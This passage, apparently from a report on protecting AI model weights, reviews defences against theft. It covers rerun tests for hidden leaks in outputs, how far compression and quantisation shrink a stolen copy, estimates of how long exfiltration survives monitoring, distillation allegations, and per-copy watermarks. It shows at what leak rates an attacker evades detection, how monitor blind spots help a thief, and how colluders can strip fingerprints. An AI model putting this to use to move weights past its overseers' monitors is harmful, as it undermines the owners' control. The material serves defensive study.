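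The threshold of 200 comes from a result about gambling. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding £200, however long the game lasts. The test is like a series of bets against the server's honesty, at odds that are fair or worse for the gambler if the server is honest. The 1 in 200 chance makes up half of the 1 per cent limit on false alarms. The other half covers the risk that the sample of clean answers made one of the estimates of q too low.

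Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four models against two simulated attackers, one of whom knew the seed. For each case they drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers. The last column gives the result at the highest leak rate they tried for an attacker with the seed:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Median answers before alarm, attacker without seed | Sequences caught, attacker with seed |
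|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 100% at 0.036 bits per token |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 100% at 0.047 bits per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0% at 0.030 bits per token |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 1.7% at 0.046 bits per token |

The test always caught the attacker who lacked the seed and never flagged an honest server. The attacker with the seed could make the leak look much more like rounding noise. The test still caught this attacker on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B at the higher leak rates, but almost never on the other two, which are mixture-of-experts models whose honest answers contain three to four times as many mismatches. In these models, rounding errors may change which sub-networks process a token, causing larger differences, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to establish this.

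They also tested Rinberg and colleagues' three token classes, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule raised an alarm on 98.4 to 100 per cent of the honest sequences and on none from the attacker without the seed, whose tokens were classed only as suspicious. The comparison is a little harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left owners to decide how to combine the flags, but it shows how quickly rare errors add up. If only 4 of the 250 honest answers in the pool contained a dangerous token, about 98 per cent of the sequences would include at least one of those answers.

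The 1 per cent guarantee holds only while prompts, hardware and software resemble those in the clean sample, so an owner would have to measure the noise again after any large change. The experiments also handled one request at a time. A busy server with constantly changing batches could produce more mismatches even without a leak, which would make a real leak harder to tell from noise.

### A full copy and a short secret

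At 0.03 bits per token, about the rate that escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a copy of the 2 TB example model would need

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 0.03 = 5.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or about 530 trillion. That is 27 times the 20 trillion tokens that the Chinchilla rule suggests for training the model. How long it would take depends on how much text the service writes. An upload limit of 100 GB a day allows about 50 billion uncompressed tokens, and at that rate the theft would take 29 years. If the owner compresses answers tenfold and uses the room to serve ten times as many customers, it would take about 3 years. In both cases the thief would have to use every answer and stay undetected for far longer than the 250 answers in the test.

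Compression and reruns overlap as defences because compression lets more tokens through the same upload limit, and each token can carry a little hidden data. The 0.5 per cent limit that Rinberg and colleagues found allows about 0.08 bits per token, if a token can otherwise carry 16. That limit lengthens the theft from 20 days to 4,000 when answers are uncompressed, but only to 400 when they are compressed tenfold.

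Stealing a smaller file takes proportionately less text. An attacker could copy out a private 100 MB adapter in 2.4 hours at 1 GB a day, but would need about 53 days at 0.03 bits per token.

Such a low rate does not protect a short secret. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 answers of the average length in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test. The 250 answers that escaped detection in that test could have carried about 2,100 bits, enough for eight keys. This matters for weights too, because companies keep encrypted backups of them. As Rinberg and colleagues point out, a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key. They recommend keeping such keys in protected hardware and guarding the key management systems as well as the servers that hold the weights.

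### Identifying a model through its API

Customers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their programs send prompts and receive answers. They can't see which model is running, and a provider could save money by using a cheaper model or a quantised version of the one it advertises. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of providers of the open model Kimi K2, in which some providers' handling of software tools was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to that of a reference version.

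If a model is open, customers can do a trusted rerun themselves. At temperature 0, the server should always choose the token with the highest score, so the rerun needs no seed. The customer downloads the weights, runs them on the provider's answers and looks for tokens that did not have the highest score. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0, so checking normal traffic requires the provider to let customers set the seed. With a shared seed, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

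Without a shared seed, a customer can compare the general pattern of the answers with the real model's, but this takes more data. One such method uses about 100 reference answers for each prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it could not reliably recognise a model quantised to 8 bits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You? (2026)* found that whether a 4-bit version can be detected depends on the model and the questions.

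Outsiders can't download a closed model, but they can compare a reseller's API with the developer's official one. *KBF (2026)* describes a test that uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the official API answers consistently and a cheaper model often answers differently. Across 16 services, the test caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and flagged none of the 16 honest services.

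A provider might also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL (2026)* looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. When another model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 cases. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest services.

The owner of a stolen model instead has to show that a service advertising a different name is running the owner's weights. The owner can run the temperature-0 check on the service's answers, as a customer can with an open model. A close match would be good grounds for suspicion, but it would not prove that the weights are bit-identical. Karvonen and colleagues often saw more than 95 per cent of tokens match even when they deliberately changed a minor setting. The published tests also start by assuming that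 the service runs the named model and look for evidence that it doesn't. A service that passes may be running that model or one too similar for the test to tell apart.

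## How small a usable copy can be

At 100 GB a day, a thief needs 20 days to take all 2 TB of the example model. But someone who only wants to run the model can do without many of those bits. If a copy a tenth of the size works nearly as well, the thief can take it in two days, and an owner who set the limit by the size of the files has much less time than expected. The limit has to be based on the smallest usable copy, and nobody knows exactly how small that is.

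### Compression that loses nothing

Lossless compression shrinks a file so that software can restore it exactly. It works on weights because part of each number is predictable. The eight exponent bits of a bfloat16 weight give its magnitude to within a factor of two, and most trained weights have similar magnitudes. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that recent models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and some of those far more often than others.

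A code can exploit this by giving short bit patterns to common exponents and long ones to rare exponents. Suppose half of a model's weights have exponent A, a quarter have B, an eighth have C and an eighth have D. Patterns of equal length would take 2 bits each. With the patterns 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

A code that encodes each exponent separately cannot average fewer bits per exponent than the entropy, which is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all exponent values, where p is the share of weights with that exponent. In this example the entropy is also 1.75 bits. In real models it is about 2.6 bits, although the format uses 8. The sign bit and 7 fraction bits look almost random and hardly compress, so a weight needs about 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits.

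Working software comes close to that figure. Zhang and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1-405B from 812 GB to 551 GB, or 10.9 bits per weight, while keeping its outputs identical bit for bit. They wanted to fit the model on one server instead of two. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026), a technical report from the internet company Cloudflare, describes a system that reduces a model's size by only about 20 per cent. The system leaves about a third of the weights uncompressed because unpacking them would take extra time for little benefit.

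The amount of redundancy in the exponent varies very little from model to model. Doubleword's *In search of wasted bits* compared models from four developers, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest, and found that their exponent entropies differed by at most about 0.05 bits. *To Compress or Not?* also reports low exponent entropy in models for other kinds of data, and argues that it results from how training distributes the weights.

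An owner can therefore put a fairly firm lower bound on the size of a bit-identical copy. At 10.6 bits per weight, the example model takes up 1.3 TB and takes 13 days to transfer out. A better compression code might exploit patterns between weights, but it would still have to store eight nearly random bits for each one. A thief can make the copy much smaller only by permanently discarding some of the bits.

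### Rounding to 8 and 4 bits

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small set of permitted values, called a grid. Four bits allow 16 values. The software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block, so that blocks of small weights get a fine grid and blocks of large weights a coarse one. If a block's grid values are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.053 lies between 0.04 and 0.06 and rounds to 0.06, an error of 0.007.

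Rounding a value to an evenly spaced grid with spacing Δ produces an error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and the average squared error is about Δ²/12. Each bit removed doubles the spacing, which quadruples the average squared error. This is the same 6 dB per bit that telephone engineers found in pulse-code modulation (PCM). Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the average squared error 256 times larger.

Developers routinely quantise their own models because smaller weights are cheaper to run. The loss in performance is now slight, at least on standard tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, compares the 16-bit versions with 8-bit and 4-bit releases on seven tests. The 8-bit releases scored almost as well as the 16-bit versions. NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, lowered the average score by 0.6 points for the model with 375 billion weights and by 1.1 points for the one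 with 32 billion.

These tests used short inputs, and *K2-Horizon* warns that they do not establish accuracy on the longest inputs the models accept. Nikulin makes a related point about agents, whose small errors can compound over many steps. Zhang and colleagues collected some cases where even 8-bit rounding visibly reduced accuracy. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 48.8 to 44.3 per cent on a set of reasoning tests. That version also rounded the model's intermediate results, which saves computing time but does not shrink a stored copy.

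At 4 bits, most of the accuracy loss comes from rounding the weights themselves. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights kept between about 94 and 97 per cent of its score on reasoning tests, depending on the method. Accuracy also depends on the 4-bit format. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) found an average accuracy gap of about 10 per cent between two such formats, and reduced it to under 1 per cent with two small additions to the worse one.

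The scales also take up space. NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which raises the average to about 4.5 bits per weight, and developers often keep the parts of a model most sensitive to lower precision at 8 or 16 bits. A "4-bit" copy of the example model would probably be closer to 600 GB than 500 GB.

### Below 4 bits

Quality drops steeply somewhere between 3 bits and 2 if nobody retrains the model afterwards. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) measured the perplexity of a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is hesitating between, so lower is better. HPTQ and GPTQ are two methods of choosing the rounded values:

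| Average bits per weight | Perplexity with HPTQ | Perplexity with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 4.125 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| 3.125 | 12.5 | 15.2 |
| 2.125 | 22.6 | 357.7 |

Published results at about 1 bit per weight differ widely. *HBLLM* (2025) reports that its 1-bit models kept 73.8 to 88.8 per cent of the original accuracy at answering questions, a loss that users would notice. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports much better figures. For example, a first-generation Llama model from 2023 with 30 billion weights averaged 64.48 on seven tests at 0.8 bits per weight, compared with 64.40 at 16 bits. Developers have since trained models of a given size on far more text, and such models may lose more accuracy when compressed this far. Seven short tests also leave much of a model's ability unmeasured.

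### The result of Brown and colleagues

A company that quantises a model wants the result to run quickly. A thief may accept a copy that needs a good deal of work before it runs well. Brown and colleagues asked how much smaller a copy could be on those terms. They shrank two Qwen2 models to several sizes, retrained each one briefly, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent:

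| Model | Bits per weight | Tokens of retraining | MMLU | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | none | 56.5 | 1 |
| | 2.03 | 1 billion | 55.5 | 1.1 times |
| | 1.15 | 1 billion | 54.9 | 1.5 times |
| | 0.58 | 1 billion | 48.4 | 2.7 times |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | none | 70.5 | 1 |
| | 3.01 | 50 million | 65.5 | 1.3 times |
| | 2.26 | 50 million | 61.2 | 1.8 times |
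| | 1.5 | 50 million | 48.5 | 2 times |

In the best-known result, at 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The retraining used a tiny fraction of the model's original training text, and a model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same retraining. The knowledge in the small copy must therefore have come from the stolen bits.

This is roughly a 14-fold reduction (16 ÷ 1.15 = 13.9), though Brown and colleagues describe it as 16-fold with no loss of performance. The last column, calculated from their reported prediction losses, shows more damage than the MMLU scores do. At 1.15 bits, the model's perplexity on ordinary web text was 1.5 times the original's. Such a copy can still pick the right answer from four options, but it would probably write noticeably worse.

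The 7-billion-weight model did much worse at a similar size, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. It also had only a twentieth of the retraining, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the larger model from the effect of less retraining.

Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B might be compressed to 0.1 bits per weight, making it 160 times smaller. At that rate, the example model would take up 12.5 GB and could be copied out in three hours. They found a very low average squared difference between the original and restored weights, but they did not run the compressed Llama-3-70B on any full set of tests.

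Information theory gives good reason to doubt that figure. If weights behave like independent draws from a bell curve around zero, storing them at R bits each leaves an average squared error of at least 2^(−2R) times their average square. That minimum is 0.4 per cent at 4 bits, 20 per cent at 1.15 bits and 87 per cent at 0.1 bits, which is hardly better than the 100 per cent error from replacing every weight with zero. Real weights have some structure that a compressor can use, so this isn't a strict floor, but a 160-fold reduction with almost no error would take an enormous amount of structure. A simpler explanation for the low error may be that larger models tend to have smaller weights, so the absolute error is smaller too.

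A low average error does not guarantee a working model. Yu and colleagues broke Llama-7B by setting one of its roughly 7 billion weights to zero, a change that barely affects the average error.

### The example model at four sizes

| Bits per weight | Size | Days to leave, whole 100 GB limit | Days to leave, a tenth of the limit | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 20 | 200 | The original |
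| 11 | 1.4 TB | 14 | 138 | Bit-identical after unpacking |
| 4 | 500 GB | 5 | 50 | About a point lost on standard tests of large recent models |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1.4 | 14 | 1.6 points lost on MMLU by a very small model; nothing comparable for large ones |

For theft of a 144 GB copy to still take the full 20 days, an owner would have to cut the limit to about 7 GB a day. The smaller copy also weakens the protection from trusted reruns in the same proportion. A leak of 0.03 bits per token, hidden in 50 billion tokens a day, would take 29 years to carry the full 2 TB but only about two years for 144 GB.

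Owners can't do much to make their weights harder to shrink. Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights had less structure to exploit, but the smallest copy of a given accuracy grew by only 3 to 10 per cent.

### How compression changes a thief's odds

Brown and colleagues also estimate the time needed to steal a model the size of GPT-4, which they take to have 1.8 trillion weights, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. In their text-only case, the thief controls 200,000 customer accounts that each receive ten pages a day, and a tenth of that text can carry hidden data. That is 4.8 billion bits, or 600 MB, a day. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, and stealing a copy 1/32 of the size would take 188 days.

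They then assume that the owner has a 0.1 per cent chance of discovering the thief on any given day. The chance of lasting T days without discovery is 0.999^T, which is about 0.2 per cent for 6,000 days and 83 per cent for 188. The same formula gives the other entries in this table:

| Bits per weight | Days needed | Success at 0.1% daily detection | Success at 1% daily detection |
|---|---|---|---|
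| 16 | 6,000 | 0.2% | practically none |
| 4 | 1,500 | 22% | less than one in a million |
| 1.15 | 431 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 (1/32 of the size) | 188 | 83% | 15% |

The 83 per cent figure depends on a copy at 0.5 bits per weight, which is smaller than any in the MMLU tests, where a model at 0.58 bits had already lost 8 points. With the 1.15-bit copy, the probability is 65 per cent.

The daily chance of detection matters even more, and Brown and colleagues call their own value "highly situational". At 0.1 per cent, an owner would take nearly three years on average to notice a thief who runs 200,000 false accounts. At 1 per cent, the thief's chance of success with the 1.15-bit copy drops from 65 per cent to about 1 in 75. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate keeps the chance of detection fixed however much the thief does, and that it leaves out the computing work of shrinking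 the model on the owner's machines, which somebody might notice.

Multiplying the daily chances together also assumes that the days are independent, but a monitor that misses something one day will often miss it the next for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitor cannot detect this thief at all, and that otherwise it has a 0.2 per cent chance of doing so each day. The average daily chance of detection is still 0.1 per cent, but the thief now has a 50 per cent chance of taking even the uncompressed model and an 84 per cent chance of taking the smallest copy. Compression helps the thief much less in this case, because most of the thief's success comes from the possibility that the monitor cannot detect the theft at all.

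Other assumptions could move the result either way. A company would retire the model long before 6,000 days had passed. Trusted reruns would cut the hidden data from nearly 5 bits per word to about a tenth of a bit, which would lengthen 188 days to more than 20 years. If each account also received one picture a day, the traffic would be 51 times greater, and the times would fall to 118 days for the full weights and under 4 for the smallest copy. The estimate is therefore a poor forecast of any real theft, but it does show correctly that, with everything else fixed, making a copy 14 times smaller cuts the time needed to steal it by the same factor.

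### Where generation loss comes back

A quantised model can be copied perfectly, like any other digital file. But copying doesn't restore the precision lost in rounding, so the owner of the 16-bit original has a better version than anyone with a quantised copy, just as the holder of a master tape had a better recording than anyone with a duplicate.

Rounding a second time on the same grid changes nothing, because every weight already has a permitted value. This is regeneration again, with the grid in place of the repeater's two voltages. If each person in the chain uses a different grid, errors build up. Take a weight of 0.46:

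1. A grid with a spacing of 0.30 turns it into 0.60.
2. A spacing of 0.25 turns 0.60 into 0.50.
3. A spacing of 0.40 turns 0.50 into 0.40.
4. The first grid, with its spacing of 0.30, now turns 0.40 into 0.30.

Rounding the original weight directly to that last grid would have given 0.60. If the errors are independent, n roundings with spacing Δ give a mean squared error of about n × Δ²/12, which has the same form as the n × N of tape noise.

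The loss is less regular than on tape, though. When the grids differ in fineness, the coarsest one causes nearly all the error. An 8-bit rounding after a 4-bit one adds about 1/256 as much squared error as the 4-bit rounding did. Error also soon stops accumulating when a weight is rounded back and forth between the same two grids, because each rounding picks the nearest permitted value and so never moves the weight further than the previous rounding did.

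Retraining between copies moves the weights off their grid points, so the next rounding adds new errors even if it uses the same grid. But unlike dubbing a tape, retraining can also repair a model, as it did for Brown and colleagues. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) describes a repair method that trains the 4-bit model to match the original's outputs. The owner can do this at any time, but someone who holds only the small copy has no original to match. Rounding and retraining also change the evidence that might identify a copy later.

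People who pass a stolen model along have little reason to round its weights again when they can duplicate the file. Generation loss therefore limits the quality of the first small copy far more than it limits how many times the model can be passed on.

### Copying ability without the weights

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. No weights leave the owner's servers, so the size of the weights doesn't limit it. The answers leave as ordinary traffic, which an upload limit has to allow, and a trusted rerun won't flag them because they are what the model should have written. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the terms of service.

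Copying a model from its answers takes surprisingly little data. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. If we assume for illustration that the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, the text would come to 32 GB, about a sixtieth of the size of the example model's weights. That would use up less than eight hours of a 100 GB daily limit. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each.

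In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made much broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted "billions of tokens across ..." from American models, and that the Chinese government probably knew. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and lists the models each company allegedly used. For instance, it says that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

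Some details in the advisory cannot be right as written. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two came out in August and September 2025, well after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong.

China rejected the advisory. The foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to BNN Bloomberg's *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington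 acted against Chinese companies. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

Independent researchers had already objected to the lack of public evidence in July, when American officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The companies that run the models hold the account records, so outsiders have had to rely largely on what those companies and the agencies say.

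A distilled model is a lossy copy, and usually a worse one than a quantised copy of the weights. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled from answers alone typically perform well below the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in April that foreign companies could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way, but said they could make similar ones to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A partial copy of the weights is useless with two-thirds missing, but distillation has no such threshold. A new model learns a little from a thousand answers and much more from a billion, so an owner cannot name an amount of text that would be safe to release.

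The advisory therefore recommends measures that don't depend on file size. The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find with other providers, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the text less useful as training material. Such measures seem to have some effect. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report from late November in which a person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its distillation. The company had by then turned to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy.

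## Marking each copy so that a leak can be traced

If an owner gives 50 customers identical copies of a model and one copy appears on a public website, the owner can't tell from the file alone which customer it came from. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, describe how Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, yet it was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. They point out that proving who owns a leaked model does not show which recipient leaked it.

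To trace a leak, the owner has to make the copies differ. A per-copy mark is a small, deliberate change to the weights that identifies one copy, much as an accidental burst of hiss can identify one tape. The owner records which customer, or which of its own servers, received each marked copy.

### Writing and reading a mark

The idea is older than today's language models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to a method for writing binary signatures into convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. A widely used version, called spread spectrum, has four steps:

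1. The owner chooses an identifier for the copy, such as a 128-bit number, and records who will receive it.
2. Software adds check bits, which make it possible to restore the identifier later even if a few bits come out wrong.
3. For each bit of the result, a secret key generates a pattern of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each of R chosen weights. The owner adds a tiny multiple of the pattern to those weights if the bit is 1, and subtracts it if the bit is 0.
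4. To read a bit from a suspect copy, the owner subtracts the original weights, multiplies each difference by its entry in the pattern and takes the average. A positive average means 1 and a negative one means 0.

In symbols, let wᵢ be an original weight, pᵢ its entry in the pattern and γ the size of the mark. Let b be +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. If someone later changes the weight by dᵢ, the suspect copy contains

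wᵢ + γ·b·pᵢ + dᵢ

Since pᵢ² is always 1, the average in step 4 comes to

γ·b + (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + p_R·d_R)/R

Here is a toy example with eight weights, a mark of 0.01 and a bit of 1:

| Pattern | Mark | Later change | Total difference | Difference × pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| −1 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| +1 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
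| −1 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| −1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| +1 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.05, for an average of about 0.006. The owner therefore correctly reads a 1, even though every later change was at least as large as the mark.

Eight weights are too few to rely on. But if the later changes are unrelated to the secret pattern, they tend to cancel out, and their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√R. Changes of about 0.02 to each of a million weights would typically leave an average of 0.00002, which is 1/500 of the mark. The owner can therefore use a much smaller mark, and nobody without the key can calculate the average.

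### A 128-bit mark in one layer

Brown and colleagues tested a mark of this kind as a defence against theft from a data centre. Their 128-bit identifier records the time and place (such as the server) that a layer of the model came from. If a thief assembled a model from pieces held on many servers, its layers could contain identifiers for several of those servers.

The size of the mark is γ = 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights marked. With a million weights, the mark changes each one by 0.6 per cent of σ, about the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values for a typical weight. The mark would then contribute six times as much to the average in step 4 as the original weights typically do, so an owner could read it without subtracting the original.

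Brown and colleagues also designed the mark to survive further training. They calculated the direction in which one batch of training text would push the layer, and removed the part of the mark in that direction. They then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens at several training speeds. Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong afterwards, and the error-correcting code restored the whole identifier. Writing the mark took 0.1 seconds on one GPU that already had the weights and data loaded.

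Those two results are consistent only if the actual error rate was well below 1.4 per cent, which "below 3 per cent" allows. The named code, BCH(511,447), has 447 data bits and 64 check bits, so it can correct about 7 errors, or 1.4 per cent of its 511 bits. At an error rate of 3 per cent there would be about 15 errors, and the code would almost always fail.

Brown and colleagues may instead have left out the 319 data positions that a 128-bit identifier does not need, though they don't say whether they did. That would shorten the code to 192 bits, with about 6 errors on average at a 3 per cent error rate. More than 7 errors would still occur about one time in five. An owner could avoid the problem by using the spare positions for more check bits.

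The experiment supports the modest conclusion that an easily added mark can survive light fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues used roughly 40 to 800 times as many tokens to repair their compressed models as they did in this fine-tuning. They marked only one layer, assuming that others would behave similarly, and did not test the mark against anyone deliberately trying to remove it.

### Rounding and merging

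A tiny mark can survive quantisation, even though quantisation rounds weights by much larger amounts. Suppose the permitted values are 0.02 apart and the mark adds 0.001 to each weight. Most weights still round to the same value, but about one in 20 is so close to a rounding boundary that the mark pushes it across, and its rounded value changes by 0.02. The average shift is therefore still 0.001.

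A PCM repeater can remove noise because the pulses reach it close to the permitted values. Trained weights are spread throughout the gaps between permitted values, so rounding them does not remove the mark in the way that regeneration removes noise. If the owner's model is already quantised, its file cannot store shifts smaller than one quantisation step, so the owner has to mark it by moving some weights a whole step.

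Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, tested a different kind of per-user mark on three models with 2 billion to 8 billion weights. They adjusted 50 rows in the table that turns tokens into numbers, so that a calculation with the user's secret key gives a result close to zero. The marks hardly affected the largest model's average score on ten tests. The owner could still detect every mark after the weights were rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, the per-user marks remained fully detectable in two models, but the detection rate fell to 84 per cent in the smallest.

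Guo and colleagues also calculated how often fine-tuning would lead the owner to the wrong person. They assumed that each of the 50 positions would pass the test 80 per cent of the time for the right key and 20 per cent of the time for a wrong one. If the owner requires at least 30 positions to pass, the right key succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Among 100,000 users, the chance that any wrong key succeeds is 0.007 per cent. The 80 per cent figure roughly matches their fine-tuning tests, but the pass rate for the smallest model was nearer 70 per cent.

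People merge models by combining the weights of two or more, usually to get the abilities of each. Averaging a marked model with an unmarked relative halves the mark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) warns that even merges with no hostile purpose may remove a watermark. It studies watermarks in the weights that give the model's text a recognisable statistical pattern, and proposes a training method to make them last longer.

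*SEAL* (2025) distinguishes two things a mark may need to do after such changes: show that a model descends from the marked one, and preserve the information in the mark. Tracing a leak requires that information. A damaged mark might still show that a model is stolen without showing whose copy it was.

### Reading a mark through a model's answers

The owner needs the suspect's weights to read a spread-spectrum mark or the per-user marks that Guo and colleagues tested. If a stolen model is available only as an online service, the mark has to affect its answers.

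One approach is to train the model to give a fixed reply to a secret trigger. Early designs used strange strings of rare words, which a service could recognise and block. *CTCC* (2025) uses ordinary conversations that contain a contradiction, such as a user saying they don't like drinking water and later that they drank three bottles of it today. The marked model gives the fixed reply when it sees the contradiction and answers consistent conversations normally. In tests on Llama 2 and Mistral models, the trigger worked every time, even after the weights were rounded to 4 bits. It worked about 80 per cent of the time when the researchers randomly disturbed 10 per cent of the input.

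*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) marks a model by training it on 100 ordinary news texts instead of teaching it a fixed reply. The owner later checks whether a suspect model assigns unusually high probability to those exact texts compared with slightly reworded versions. At a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5 per cent of other texts, the test recognised 97 to 100 per cent of the training texts. The test requires the probabilities behind the suspect model's answers, which many services do not reveal.

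Both of these methods are meant to prove ownership. To trace a leak, the owner needs a different mark for each recipient, and training the model separately for each one would be expensive. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network that reads a description of a trigger and the reply it should produce, such as a user ID, and generates a small set of weight changes to add to the model. They counted a mark as passing if a statistical test showed that the trigger made the model's reply significantly more similar to the intended one. On 15 models with up to 7 billion weights, 96 to 100 per cent of the marks passed, and at least 94 per cent still did when the weights were stored at 8 bits. Passing this test is weaker evidence than reading back an exact ID, which matters because two customers' IDs may differ by only one digit.

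Liu and colleagues designed their system to trace copies of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few sub-networks, called experts. The owner gives each customer a code with 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols, and trains a small adapter for each of the 64 combinations of position and symbol. To mark a copy, the owner merges the 16 adapters that match the customer's code, with no further training. Each position also has a secret trigger that makes the router select an expert representing the symbol in that position.

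An owner who has the weights can watch which experts the triggers activate or look for the adapters directly. Both methods identified every unaltered copy correctly, even with 10,000 possible customers. Looking for the adapters worked better on heavily quantised models. With two common rounding methods, it recovered all the marks even at 2 bits.

An owner who can see only text can still identify the copy, because each trigger slightly changes which words are likely. The owner builds candidate copies and works out which one would be most likely to give the service's answers. With 128 questions per copy, Liu and colleagues recovered the full code in 234 of 240 tests. Their test for unmarked models gave no false alarms, but they tried it only on the original versions of the same five models.

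They describe the loss of quality as negligible. On four tests of mathematics, programming, facts and reading, the marked models kept 96.9 per cent of the original accuracy on average, but some drops were much larger. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent in reading comprehension, and Moonlight from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent in programming, which a customer would probably notice.

### When recipients compare copies

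Giving each recipient a different copy creates a new weakness, because recipients can compare their copies. Suppose Alice's copy has the code 0110 and Bob's has 0011. The codes differ in the second and fourth bits, so Alice and Bob can find where those bits are stored. They can then make a copy with the code 0111, which may belong to an innocent customer. This is called collusion. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998) proposed codes that still identify a member of the colluding group.

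Such codes rely on the positions where the colluders' copies agree. Alice's and Bob's copies both have a 0 in the first position and a 1 in the third, so comparing the files does not reveal where those bits are. The usual assumption is that colluders cannot change bits they haven't found. With a long enough code, the shared bits and the choices the group makes elsewhere are enough to identify its members.

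The length needed depends mainly on c, the largest number of colluders the owner wants to withstand. Boneh and Shaw's code grows roughly with c⁴. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, found one that grows with c² and proved that no code can do better by more than a constant factor. It works as follows:

1. For each position, the owner secretly draws a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
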